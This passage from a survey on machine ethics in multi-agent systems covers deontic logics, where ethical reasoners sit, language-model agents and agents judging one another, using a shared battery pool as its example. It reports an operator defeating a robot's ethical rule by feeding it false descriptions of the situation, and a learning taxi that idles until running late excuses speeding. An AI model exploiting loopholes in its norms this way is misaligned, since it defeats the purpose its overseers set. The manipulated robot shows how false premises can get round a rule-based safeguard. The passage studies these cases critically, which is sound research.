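B prefers P3 to P2 and P2 to P1. It applies P3 first, which eliminates lying but permits both telling the truth and refusing to answer. B then breaks the tie with P2, which permits only refusing, so refusing is the rightful action. Without the tie-breaking rule, B would stop after P3 and face a dilemma between refusing and telling the truth.

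The example is a weak test of the ranking, because refusing passes all three principles and would win under any order. The difficult moral questions are in the individual entries, which Cointe and colleagues fill in by hand. One is whether saving B is a serious enough reason to give A away. Another is whether refusing breaks the rule to prevent murders, given that C has threatened to kill B. If it does, refusing fails P2 as well, and B is left with a dilemma even after breaking ties. Cointe and colleagues accept that the principles need more precise definitions and that their model has no degrees of desire or rightness.

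### When an agent has already broken a rule

The judgment process doesn't dictate a logic for the rules. The oldest candidate is standard deontic logic, in which O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*". Formally, O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, meaning every world that complies with all the norms. An action is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it. The logic has three characteristic principles:

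- **K:** If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*.
- **D:** If O*p*, then not O¬*p*. Obligations never conflict.
- **Necessitation:** Every logical truth is obligatory.

In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) model two hospital robots, one that can end a patient's life support and one that can delay pain medication. They compare four ethical codes that require or forbid these actions. To test whether a code guarantees the best outcome, they use a theorem prover to check whether it permits any other outcome. Only the code that forbids both actions passes, and the check took about 2.6 seconds. A code that only forbids delaying the medication fails because the other robot may still end life support.

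The logic fails when an agent violates one obligation and a second, called a contrary-to-duty obligation, specifies what it must do next. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic example in 1963, and the same problem can arise in the battery pool. Let *c* mean that the agent contributes and *r* that it reports a shortfall.

1. The agent must contribute: O*c*.
2. It must be that if the agent contributes, it does not report a shortfall: O(*c* → ¬*r*).
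3. If the agent does not contribute, it must report a shortfall: ¬*c* → O*r*.
4. The agent does not contribute: ¬*c*.

Most people would see nothing inconsistent in these four sentences. But standard deontic logic allows the following derivation:

5. From 2 and K: if O*c*, then O¬*r*.
6. From 1 and 5: O¬*r*. The agent must not report a shortfall.
7. From 3 and 4: O*r*. The agent must report a shortfall.
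8. From 7 and D: not O¬*r*, which contradicts line 6.

Line 6 relies on what the agent should have done, and line 7 on what it actually did. Both inferences look reasonable, but accepting both produces a contradiction in this logic. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the agent can derive that it must contribute, that it must not, and that it must cut off its neighbours' power.

Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much. If the programmer writes the second as *c* → O¬*r*, it follows from the fact that the agent doesn't contribute, so it adds nothing. If the programmer writes the third as O(¬*c* → *r*), it follows from O*c*. But O(¬*c* → ¬*r*) also follows from O*c*, so the rule no longer determines whether a defaulting agent should report.

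The same structure occurs in real law. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives an example that combines the European Union's data protection regulation with an ordinary customer agreement. A company must process personal data lawfully, must keep the data if the processing was lawful, and must erase the data if it was not. The researchers encoded these rules in standard deontic logic and added the fact that the company had processed some data unlawfully. A theorem prover found a contradiction within milliseconds. Because any statement follows from a contradiction in this logic, it also proved an obligation to kill a person named Mary.

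### Logics that can handle violations

Conditional deontic logics replace O*r* with O(*r*/¬*c*), "*r* is obligatory, given ¬*c*". In system E, which the logician Lennart Åqvist devised, this is true if *r* holds in all the best worlds where ¬*c* holds. The battery rules fit the following ranking, from best to worst:

1. The agent contributes and does not report a shortfall.
2. The agent contributes and reports a shortfall.
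3. The agent does not contribute and reports a shortfall.
4. The agent does not contribute and does not report a shortfall.

The best world overall includes a contribution. The best world with a contribution has no report, and the best world without one has a report. All three duties can therefore be true together, even when the agent fails to contribute. The agent has still breached its first duty, but reporting is now the best it can do. However, O(*r*/¬*c*) and ¬*c* no longer yield plain O*r*. The program has to work out which facts the agent can no longer change, and then determine what is obligatory given those facts.

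Exceptions to a rule need separate treatment from duties that apply once the rule is broken. A household that keeps its unit to run a medical device may have done nothing wrong, while one that keeps it out of greed is still in breach after reporting the shortfall. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a rule that cottages must not have fences. If there is a fence anyway, it must be white, but cottages by the sea are allowed fences. Painting an inland fence white makes it less bad but still not acceptable. A fence by the sea breaks no rule, so it can be any colour.

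Defeasible deontic logic is designed to handle rules that have exceptions. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof in this logic as resembling an argument. The program finds a rule that supports its conclusion, then must show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or loses to a higher-ranked rule. For example, "if you have a spare unit, you must contribute" can lose to "if a medical device needs the unit, you must keep it". The logic also has compensatory obligations, which arise when a duty is violated.

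Answer set programming takes a more computational approach. The programmer writes rules, and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them, called answer sets. The language has two kinds of negation: `-p` means that *p* is definitely false, while `not p` means only that the program cannot establish *p*. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write obligations as constraints that rule out unacceptable worlds. In their style, the battery example becomes:

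```
-contribute :- not contribute, not -contribute.
:- contribute, not -report.
:- -contribute, not report.
-contribute.
```

The first line encodes the duty to contribute. If the program can't establish whether the agent contributed, it uses this line to infer that the agent didn't, but that inference makes the line's own condition false. The solver can't satisfy such a loop, so it rejects the world. The next two lines rule out worlds where the agent contributes but doesn't refrain from reporting, or doesn't contribute and doesn't report. The last line states that the agent didn't contribute, so the first line no longer applies. If the solver can consider both reporting and not reporting, it finds one acceptable world, in which the agent reports the shortfall.

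This is short and easy to run, but it no longer contains the original duty. Gupta and colleagues compare this to how people drop an obligation once they can't meet it. But in a group, the neighbours may want compensation, so they need a record that the agent broke its duty. One of Gupta and colleagues' variants derives a separate fact whenever the program ignores an obligation. A designer could use that fact as the record, but would still have to distinguish violations from legitimate exceptions.

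Hatschka and colleagues instead use weak constraints, which an answer set may break for a penalty. Each constraint has a priority level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total penalty at the highest level, then moves down. A designer could put the medical device on a higher level than the pool, so that no number of contributions would outweigh it. If the duties were on the same level, three minor ones with a weight of 1 each could together balance a major one with a weight of 3. Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on a version of Pac-Man with ethical rules, using it to filter out actions that broke them. The agent scored about as well as in earlier work and behaved more ethically.

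LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues, lets the designer switch between logics. It uses higher-order logic, which can make statements about properties and functions as well as objects. The designer defines the meaning of a deontic logic inside Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). Defining system E, one such deontic logic, takes about 30 lines. Existing theorem provers can then search for proofs in that logic, and model finders can search for examples that show a set of rules to be consistent. Benzmüller and colleagues also cite a proof that the translation of system E into higher-order logic is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid.

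LogiKEy has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory, and the application. A bad result in one layer can lead the designer to revise a lower one. For example, when the data protection rules produced a contradiction, Benzmüller and colleagues removed it by changing the logic to system E. LogiKEy's disadvantage is that it relies on higher-order logic, which is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often causes no difficulty in practice. Still, a battery agent that must decide by nightfall would be safer with a simpler logic, and its designer could use LogiKEy beforehand to look for contradictions.

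| Formalism | What it adds | Violated duties | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Obligation, permission, prohibition | Can produce contradictions | Decidable |
| System E | Obligations under a condition | Original duty remains in force | Decidable |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Exceptions and ranked rules | Compensatory obligations | Efficient provers exist |
| Answer set programming | Defaults, exceptions, weighted norms | Duty switched off or broken at a cost | Fast solvers |
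| Higher-order logic (LogiKEy) | Almost any of these logics, and combinations | Depends on the chosen logic | Undecidable in general |

For a single battery agent with a few dozen rules, answer set programming looks like the most practical choice, provided the programmer records violations separately. Researchers have not settled on one logic for general use. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) still addresses Chisholm's problem, more than sixty years after it was posed, and *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) argues for keeping several logics in use. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes the use of LogiKEy in the classroom.

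### Obligations that depend on what others know

The logics so far can include other agents, but they don't represent what those agents know. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, addresses this with Deontic Action Model Logic. Every possible world has a number for how desirable it is. For each available action, an agent works out which worlds it would consider possible afterwards and averages their values. It ought to take the action with the highest average.

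The miners' puzzle shows that what an agent ought to do depends on what it knows. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking either shaft saves five on average, so the rescuer ought to block neither, even though blocking one of them would certainly have saved more.

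Cignarale's two-agent example concerns an obligation to inform. A patient needs one of two drugs. The first works almost every time, but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time, with or without the allergy. Alice, who chooses the drug, doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, but Bethany knows that the patient does. From Alice's point of view, the first drug has an average value of 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first, which will fail. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, the value of the first drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second, so Bethany ought to tell her.

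The battery pool can produce the same kind of duty. Suppose a utilitarian agent thinks the pool is equally likely to be working, in which case it multiplies contributions by 1.6, or to have the fault, in which case it multiplies them by 0.9. The average is 1.25, so the agent ought to contribute. A neighbour that knows about the fault ought to tell the agent, because each further contribution would waste 0.1 units.

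The logic would need more development before it could run the pool. It treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely and assumes that all agents assign the same values to them. It also leaves out simultaneous actions, so it cannot represent the basic battery game, in which all four agents choose at once.

### Different standpoints and shared words

Agents can agree on the facts and still judge them differently. In *NAEL*, Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) propose a system that combines three logics. Deontic logic represents obligations. Standpoint logic represents what holds from another agent's perspective, using expressions of the form From(agent, proposition). Subjective logic divides each belief into degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. A battery agent could use standpoint logic to record that, for the household with the medical device, losing 0.6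 units is a serious harm.

NAEL estimates how far each action's results would depart from what each agent expects or prefers, adds an allowance for uncertainty in the environment, and chooses the action with the lowest total. Lerma and Peñaloza illustrate this with an agent that divides water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. One plan gives the communities 70% and 30% of the water, while the other gives them 40% each and the sanctuary 20%. The agent picks the second plan if its total is lower, even if this conflicts with a short-term obligation. Lerma and Peñaloza give no measured results.

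A danger in this example is that the agent may give a community's needs less weight because the data about them are very uncertain. A village could then get less water because its sensor is broken. Uncertainty about someone's needs is a reason to find out more, and may even be a reason for extra caution.

Standpoints are hard to compare unless the agents use words in the same way. Suppose all four battery agents have the rule "do not contribute if it causes harm". If one programmer counts any loss of power as harm, that agent will never contribute, since its household always loses 0.6 units by contributing. If another programmer counts only danger to health, that agent usually will contribute. Cointe and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all agents share one ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary that defines terms and the relations between them.

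SUMO is a general ontology with more than 20,000 concepts and 80,000 statements about them. The Formal Ethics Ontology is an early attempt to add ethical theories to it. Its developer, zariuq (2022), in *Formalization of Ethical Theory*, tests it on a simplified organ-transplant dilemma with one dying patient and one healthy potential donor. A theorem prover can derive when the surgery takes place under three theories:

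- Under the duty-based theory, it takes place if there is informed consent.
- Under virtue ethics, it takes place if there is consent and the surgeon has practical wisdom.
- Under utilitarianism, it takes place if and only if utility is higher after the surgery than before.

These proofs conclude that the surgeon will operate, rather than that the surgeon is permitted to. SUMO can express permission, but the format it exports to theorem provers didn't handle operators like this one well. The developer also ran out of time to include the fact that healthy primates have two kidneys, so taking one doesn't necessarily kill the donor. Without facts like this, a prover calculating utility can't distinguish removing a kidney from removing a heart. A shared definition of "harm" therefore depends on a lot of everyday knowledge.

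### Translating written norms with language models

Writing these rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether language models could translate part of Australia's consumer protection code for telecommunications into defeasible deontic logic. They divided the code's section on complaints into 22 passages, gave the models instructions and three worked examples, and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts.

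One of the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-4o after additional training on 44 other passages from the code. Of the 45 rules it produced, 36 (80%) matched an expert rule in both condition and conclusion, but it missed 31% of the experts' rules. In this comparison, the models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly, but they often included too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones.

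The models also used different names for the same thing. The experts had one term for a complaint that the supplier can resolve within 15 days, but the models wrote `resolveIn15Days`, `resolvedBy15Days` and `cannotResolveIn15Days`. A logic program treats these as unrelated, so a rule that depends on one term won't apply when only another is present. In one case, a rule allowed the supplier to close a complaint after complying with certain other clauses, but no other rule could establish that it had complied. When given a list of earlier terms, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places.

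Some of the mismatches are not errors, because the scoring also penalised models for rules that the law supports but the experts left out. Experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of Australian copyright law. When they worked independently, only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. This is a good reason to build the shared vocabulary before writing any rules.

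Horner and colleagues tested models that are now well behind the best available, so current error rates are probably lower, but better models won't settle disagreements about what a law means. The experiment also left out the ranking of which rule takes priority in a conflict, because the chosen text rarely required it. A battery agent would need that ranking to determine whether the medical device takes priority over the pool. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same request even with settings meant to prevent this, so a person should check and fix the rules before any agent uses them.

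### Valid reasoning from false premises

A valid derivation guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. Suppose the agent with the medical device follows the rule "contribute if at least two others do", which should leave it with at least 1.2 units. Two neighbours announce that they will contribute, then keep their units. From the false premise that they will contribute, the agent derives that it should too, and a proof assistant would accept the derivation. The agent contributes and receives 0.4 units, and the device stops.

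Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, describes a robot with one ethical rule: do not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to your operator. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it knocks the tower down because it has no rule linking the movement to the result. After its programmers add one, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. Once the programmers have taught it to trust its sensors, the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away. The ethical rule stays the same throughout, and each time the robot applies it correctly to a false description of the situation.

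The programmers then make the robot stop believing anyone who has given it an unethical order. This stops the dishonest operator, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest one who forgot which tower was which and can't explain the mistake. Briggs suggests the robot could ask whether the operator knows the rule, understands what the order would do and still wants it carried out. But it would then have to decide whether to believe the answers.

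## Deciding where in the system the reasoner sits

Briggs's robot went wrong because somebody else controlled what it believed. Where the designer puts a reasoner largely determines what it can find out and whether it can still stop an action. In a multi-agent system, the four main places are inside each agent, beside each agent, in separate judging agents, and in an institution that all the agents share.

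### One decision in four places

Suppose two of the battery agents have committed their units for the evening and a third has refused. The household with the medical device decides last. It will end with 1.8 units if it keeps its own and 1.2 if it contributes, so the device will run either way. Its owner accepts that the device must keep running and that, as long as it does, the household should contribute whenever at least two others do. The household should therefore contribute tonight.

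If the reasoner sits inside the agent, the agent uses it to judge the ethics of its own options before acting. The agent would like to keep the unit, but its rules classify only contributing as moral, so it contributes. Nobody else learns that it has a reasoner.

The arbiter can be a separate program beside the agent. An ordinary planner that only minimises the bill lists both options and ranks keeping first. The arbiter then checks the list against the rules, removes keeping and returns contributing. The planner can come from a company that doesn't know the rules.

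Judging agents intervene later, after the agent has acted. Suppose the household's agent learns by trial and error, and tonight it keeps the unit. A health judge gives it 1 because the device ran, and a fairness judge gives it 0. The agent receives the average, 0.5, whereas contributing would have earned it 1. After enough evenings it learns to contribute, but the judges don't prevent tonight's shortfall in the pool.

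In the fourth arrangement, the pool itself publishes the duty to contribute as a norm, reads the meters and fines violators 0.7 units. The fine exceeds the 0.6 units they gain by not contributing, so even a purely selfish agent contributes.

### An arbiter fed by several kinds of evidence

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces arbiters to the "ethical governor" that Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted any command to use lethal force, gathered evidence about the situation in logical form and checked it against prohibitions and obligations. If the command broke any of them, the governor vetoed it. Otherwise it searched for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to hit the target with the least collateral damage.

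A robotics group in Bristol built a "consequence engine" that simulates how each possible action would affect the robot and people nearby. The robot can then leave its own task to intercept someone heading for danger.

Dennis and Fisher noticed that such projects concentrated on the final decision. The projects gathered evidence with very simple methods or used information the researchers supplied in advance. The weapons governor, for example, depended on targets being identified accurately in the confusion of battle. Different ethical considerations also need different kinds of evidence. A simulation can predict a collision, but it can't establish whether an action threatens somebody's autonomy, and it is unlikely to predict how private information will spread within a family.

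They therefore propose a single arbiter that draws on several evidential reasoners:

1. The underlying system sends its options to the arbiter.
2. Each evidential reasoner examines the options for one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and expresses its findings in logic or equations.
3. The arbiter applies its rules to the findings and returns a decision.

In the battery household, a forecaster could report that two neighbours are contributing, and a health monitor could report that contributing would leave 1.2 units for a device that needs 1. The arbiter needs only the two rules and their ranking, not medical knowledge.

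The arbiter is declarative, which means that its program states what follows from what and leaves the order of computation to a solver. This makes the rules easier to read and verify. Dividing the work this way also helps when time is short, because each evidential reasoner can use whatever fast method suits its feature while the arbiter runs a small logic program. But the arbiter cannot detect a wrong report, so false premises can mislead it as they misled Briggs's robot.

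An arbiter that only filters is also limited to the options it receives. If the planner proposes only keeping the unit or selling it outside the street, the arbiter cannot order a contribution. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* describes a 2019 design by Bremner and colleagues in which the ethical layer can request new plans. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a reasoner may sometimes need to question people too. For example, a home robot might ask whether a smoker knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke without further comment.

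Their paper presents a design, not a working system, and they concede that the design alone solves none of the challenges they list.

### Judging agents in a simulated smart grid

*A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) places the reasoner in judging agents, separate from the agents that act. Learning agents distribute electricity in a simulated neighbourhood, and the judging agents reward them for respecting moral values. The thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* (Chaput, 2022) gives the details.

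The smaller neighbourhood has 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and the larger one has 80 households, 20 offices and a school. A separate learning agent manages each building. At every step it observes, among other things, its stored energy, its occupants' comfort, the hour and how equal comfort is across the neighbourhood. It then decides simultaneously how much energy to draw from the local grid, draw from storage, store, give away, buy and sell.

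Each of the four judges represents one value:

- Security of supply: agents should meet their occupants' needs.
- Affordability: they should not pay too much.
- Inclusiveness: comfort should be similar across buildings.
- Environmental sustainability: agents should avoid trading with the national grid.

The judges are ETHICAA agents that keep the moral values and rules but leave out the components for choosing an action, since they only assess what others have already done.

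A judge labels each of the six quantities moral, immoral or neutral. Under one sustainability rule, for example, buying up to 100 watts from the national grid is moral and buying more is immoral. The judge's score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels, or 0.5 if every label is neutral. The agent's reward is the average of the judges' scores. In a simplified example with two judges and three quantities, the first judge gives one moral and two neutral labels, for a score of 1. The second gives one moral and two immoral labels, for a score of 1/3, so the reward is 2/3.

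The researchers switched judges on and off during a run to test whether the learners could adapt to a change in ethics. One schedule started with only the affordability judge, then added sustainability at step 2,000, inclusiveness at step 4,000 and security of supply at step 6,000. The opposite schedule started with all four judges and removed those three at the same steps.

Chaput and colleagues report that the learners adapted to the rules as they changed. In the thesis, Chaput measures success by the average reward across agents at the end of a run, with ten runs per scenario. When a single judge was active throughout, agents scored nearly 1 on affordability and on security of supply, but only about 0.5 on inclusiveness. Scores did not differ significantly between the two neighbourhoods (p = 0.74), which Chaput takes as a sign that the method scales. In a second version, AJAR, the judges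 weigh arguments for and against an action instead of applying logic rules. Agents trained by these judges scored above 0.9 in every scenario.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the same judges train and grade the agents. A high score shows that the agents learned what the judges reward, which may not be what residents want. The schedule that removes judges is also an easier test than the one that adds them, because its final score covers only affordability, which agents learn almost perfectly anyway, rather than all four values.

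Rules with sharp thresholds can also make learning harder. If a judge approves only of agents that use at most 10% more energy than average, an agent that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets no credit for the improvement. Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a trained agent will comply with the rules.

Averaging the judges' scores is the most worrying part of the design for the household with the medical device. Suppose four judges score the household's agent, one of them on health, on an evening when contributing would stop the device but satisfy the other three judges. Contributing earns 0.75 and keeping the unit earns 0.25, so the agent learns to cut off the device. Chaput also tried using the lowest score as the reward in AJAR, but here both actions would earn 0, so the agent would not learn which is worse.

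### Judges that leave after training

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) keeps norm violations separate from the ordinary reward. Its architecture, π-NoCCHIO, combines AJAR, which Alcaraz had worked on, with two other designs. Pinocchio stands for the learning agent, and his adviser, Jiminy Cricket, stands for a set of "avatars", symbolic models of what stakeholders such as a taxi company and the police consider relevant. After each action, the avatars' arguments determine whether a norm applied or the circumstances justified an exception.

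The agent learns two numbers for every action: how much reward to expect and how many violations. It first discards every action that doesn't minimise violations, then picks the most rewarding of those left. In one example, a taxi has four options:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road for a passenger | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
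| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If it subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty.

Alcaraz tested the architecture with one simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid. Three norms required it to stay off the pavement, keep to the speed limit and not stop on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without breaking a norm.

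The owner can remove the avatars after training. The deployed taxi then contains none of the stakeholders' private reasoning and spends no time consulting it. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident. The disadvantage is that a new norm has no effect until somebody retrains the taxi. An operator can impose or lift a known norm, but only if the training included such interventions.

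The taxi also exploited a loophole. In a version with no penalty for waiting before it had a passenger, it idled until evening, when running late would excuse speeding. It broke no norm, but the service was poor. The grid had only one taxi, so the experiment doesn't show how several such agents would affect one another.

### Institutions that publish and enforce norms

Institutions can govern agents that nobody else can inspect or retrain. Dignum and Dignum point to a long line of research on electronic institutions, which are software environments where agents take on roles and interact through set protocols. JaCaMo, the platform on which Chaput ran the logic-based judges, has separate components for programming the agents, their environment and their organisation.

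A role both grants and limits authority. In Dignum and Dignum's example, a boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to the boss's home. Similarly, a pool coordinator might have the authority to call for a spare unit, but not to decide when a household runs its washing machine.

The pool's designer has to choose between preventing violations and penalising them. A controller that automatically takes the fourth unit whenever two neighbours contribute would prevent cheating, but it would also take the unit on a night when the medical device needed extra power. A fine leaves the decision with the household, which can break the norm, explain why and ask for the fine back.

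The wording of a norm affects how easily the pool can enforce it. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, distinguish directives about conduct, which an observer can check while the agent acts, from those about outcomes, which may take time to appear and be hard to attribute. The pool can check "contribute your spare unit" at the meter, but to enforce "let no household run short" it would have to wait until morning and then work out who caused the shortage.

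### Comparing the four placements

An internal reasoner or an arbiter delays every action, though applying the rules may take little of that time. Alcaraz resolved a network of 2,000 arguments with 13,000 attacks between them in an average of 6 milliseconds on a laptop processor. Simulating what neighbouring agents might do could take much longer. Judges add no delay to an agent's decisions once training is over. An institution with simple norms adds little delay, although disputes about fines could last for days.

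Internal reasoners and arbiters can keep facts about the medical device inside the home. Judges need more data. Chaput's logic-based judges receive the judged agent's observations and actions, while the AJAR judges receive data from every agent so that they can compare one household with the average. An institution may need only meter readings unless a household asks for an exemption, in which case the household has to explain why it needs one.

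A faulty internal reasoner or arbiter affects one household, unless all four households run the same faulty code. The designer also has to decide what happens when an arbiter crashes. If the battery does nothing without the arbiter's approval, a crash could cut power to the device. A judge with a bad rule mistrains every agent it rewards, and if an institution goes offline, enforcement stops for everyone.

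The ethical rules are easiest to update when the reasoner sits in an institution, provided the agents can read the new norm or respond to the new fine. With judges, the designer replaces one program, but the learners follow the old rules until they have adapted to the new ones. An owner can change an arbiter's rules without touching the planner, but on a street with four arbiters, four owners have to install the change.

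An internal reasoner gives the fullest explanation because it can cite the rules that produced the action. An arbiter can explain why it rejected an option, but not why the planner proposed it. A judge can explain a reward, but not the choice a learner makes after thousands of rewards. Even a complete list of rules may not help much. Chaput recalls that doctors found MYCIN, an early medical expert system, hard to understand although it could show which rules it had used.

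The differences are largest when an outsider takes over one of the four batteries with an agent that has no ethical reasoner. The neighbours' internal reasoners can only respond to what that agent does, for example by following a conditional duty. The pool could require the newcomer to install an arbiter, which would work with any planner that submits its options for approval. Judges can score the newcomer, but the scores affect its behaviour only if it learns from them. An institution has the most leverage because it can fine or exclude the newcomer.

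For the battery street, the best choice is probably an institution for the duty to contribute, plus an arbiter in the household with the medical device. The table gives more general advice.

| Placement | Choose it when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inside each agent | You design the agent yourself and its decisions depend on private facts | No control over other agents |
| Arbiter beside each agent | The planner is ready-made or opaque, and bad actions would be hard to undo | Relies on the evidence and options it receives |
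| Separate judging agents | The agents learn, situations vary too much for complete rules, and mistakes during training do no harm | No guarantee of compliance, and slow to adapt |
| Shared institution | Strangers come and go, and their conduct is easy to observe | Needs effective sanctions, and a failure affects everyone |

### Language-model agents

A household's agent might also be a language model that reads messages, makes plans and operates the battery through software tools. The simplest way to make it consider norms is to include them in its instructions and ask it to reason about them. The alternative is to have an external symbolic reasoner rule on its proposals.

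Asking the model has two advantages. Nobody has to translate the norms into logic, and the model can deal with cases that whoever wrote the norms never considered. If a neighbour writes that her daughter has a fever and she would rather keep tonight's unit, a capable model can distinguish this from greed, while a symbolic reasoner with no term for fever cannot.

Dignum and Dignum object that a model's past behaviour doesn't guarantee what it will do next. In their example, a user asks for flights to a conference and gets a return flight after the last session. The next time, the user makes the same request and gets a return flight on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale. They also describe an agent that can't get an appointment with the right person, so it makes one with somebody else who is free. Better models will make such mistakes rarer, but this doesn't answer the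 objection, because a model that rarely makes mistakes could still make one on the next request.

An external reasoner can give a limited guarantee. If the battery accepts commands only from the reasoner, nothing the model writes can override a rule directly. But the reasoner still needs facts, and Alcaraz suggests that a language model could extract them from text, images or sound, though this would take more computing. Suppose a neighbour writes, "Count me in unless the forecast changes." The model has to record whether the neighbour will contribute, will not, or might. If it records a firm yes and the neighbour backs out, the reasoner has a false premise. It would be safer to let the model answer "unknown" and have the reasoner count that neighbour as a non-contributor whenever the device is at stake.

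Messages between agents can also reveal private information. Dignum and Dignum imagine a person who wants to avoid a visitor and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. If the host's agent doesn't know, it might ask the visitor and mention who wants the information. Traditional agent systems distinguish "tell me if you know" from "find out for me". A battery agent could use the first type of request to ask about tomorrow's contributions without prompting enquiries that reveal its household's medical needs.

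Dignum and Dignum support their case with arguments and examples rather than experiments, and Alcaraz tested a learning taxi, not a language model. A direct test would compare the same model under the same norms, supplied either in its instructions or through an external reasoner. It would have to count both norm violations and refusals to take harmless actions. Without such results, it seems sensible to let the model interpret messages and propose actions, and to reserve the external reasoner for the few rules whose violation would do serious harm.

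Sileno and Zurek describe two ways of connecting symbolic reasoning to a model. Symbolic rules can check a behaviour after the model has selected it, or symbolic reasoning can take part in the selection. For the second approach, they cite PL-Guard, a 2026 system that applies probabilistic logic to language-model guardrails.

Their own architecture treats norms as limits and values as goals. In a situation *s*, the agent considers only the acceptable actions, AR(*s*), and chooses the action *a* that maximises *v*(*s*, *a*), its measure of how well the action promotes its values. Suppose a household values only its own power, and the pool's norm is to contribute whenever at least two others do. If all three neighbours contribute, the household could get 2.2 by keeping its unit, but the norm rules that out, so it contributes and gets 1.6. If only one neighbour contributes, the norm allows either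 action and the household keeps its unit. In a hybrid agent, a language model could estimate *v* while a logic program works out AR(*s*).

When an agent's norms conflict and leave no acceptable action, its role determines which norm it sets aside. A household agent might be both a carer and a pool member, with the carer's norms taking priority whenever the device is at risk.

Sileno and Zurek also compare an agent's own norms with those of the group, using four grades. With the same pool norm, the grades work out as follows:

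- **Strongly acceptable:** The agent's norms match the group's exactly.
- **Weakly acceptable:** The norms differ but never clash. One example is an agent with a duty to contribute every evening.
- **Weakly unacceptable:** The agent's norms clash with the group's but don't require anything the group forbids. An agent that regards contributing as optional falls here.
- **Strongly unacceptable:** The agent's norms require something the group forbids. An agent with a duty to hold its unit in reserve every evening is an example.

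They separately grade whether an agent endorses a norm by checking whether the required action meets a minimum standard on each of the agent's values. An agent can therefore comply with a norm it doesn't endorse.

The architecture is a conceptual sketch, untested on working agents, but the pool could use the grades when a newcomer applies. It could admit agents with either acceptable grade, rely on fines for the weakly unacceptable ones and negotiate exemptions with the rest. An agent with no norms would count as weakly unacceptable because it rules nothing out, yet it might contribute reliably to avoid the fine. The grades also depend on newcomers declaring their norms honestly, so the pool would need to monitor their behaviour.

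## Letting agents judge one another and choose partners

To monitor a newcomer, the pool's members have to decide whether its actions each evening are right. In ethical judgment of others, an agent uses its reasoner to assess what another agent did. The judge runs the same four-step process it uses for its own choices, then checks whether the resulting set of rightful actions includes the other agent's action. The verdict depends on whose beliefs, rules and principles the judge uses.

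### Three kinds of judgment

Cointe and colleagues classify these judgments by how much the judge knows about the other agent:

- **Blind judgment** uses the judge's own beliefs, desires, rules and principles. The judge knows only what the other agent did.
- **Partially informed judgment** replaces some of these with the other agent's. The judge might know the other's view of the situation, its moral rules and values, or its ethical principles and their ranking.
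- **Fully informed judgment** replaces all of them, so the judge reproduces the other agent's entire reasoning.

In their example, Little John gives money to Peter. Robin Hood believes that only Paul is poor, so the one action he considers rightful is giving to Paul. His blind judgment is that Little John acted unethically. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin Hood repeats the judgment using Little John's beliefs but keeping his own ethics, he finds Little John ethical, so the first verdict came from their disagreement about who was poor.

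Similarly, in the battery pool, the household's agent may keep its unit on a night when the medical device needs extra power. A neighbour that sees only the meter reading records a breach, but one that knows about the device can apply the same rules and find nothing wrong. Knowing another agent's moral rules also lets a judge hold that agent to the duties of its role, as people hold a doctor to a medical code. Knowing the other agent's principles helps the judge predict how that agent will judge it in turn.

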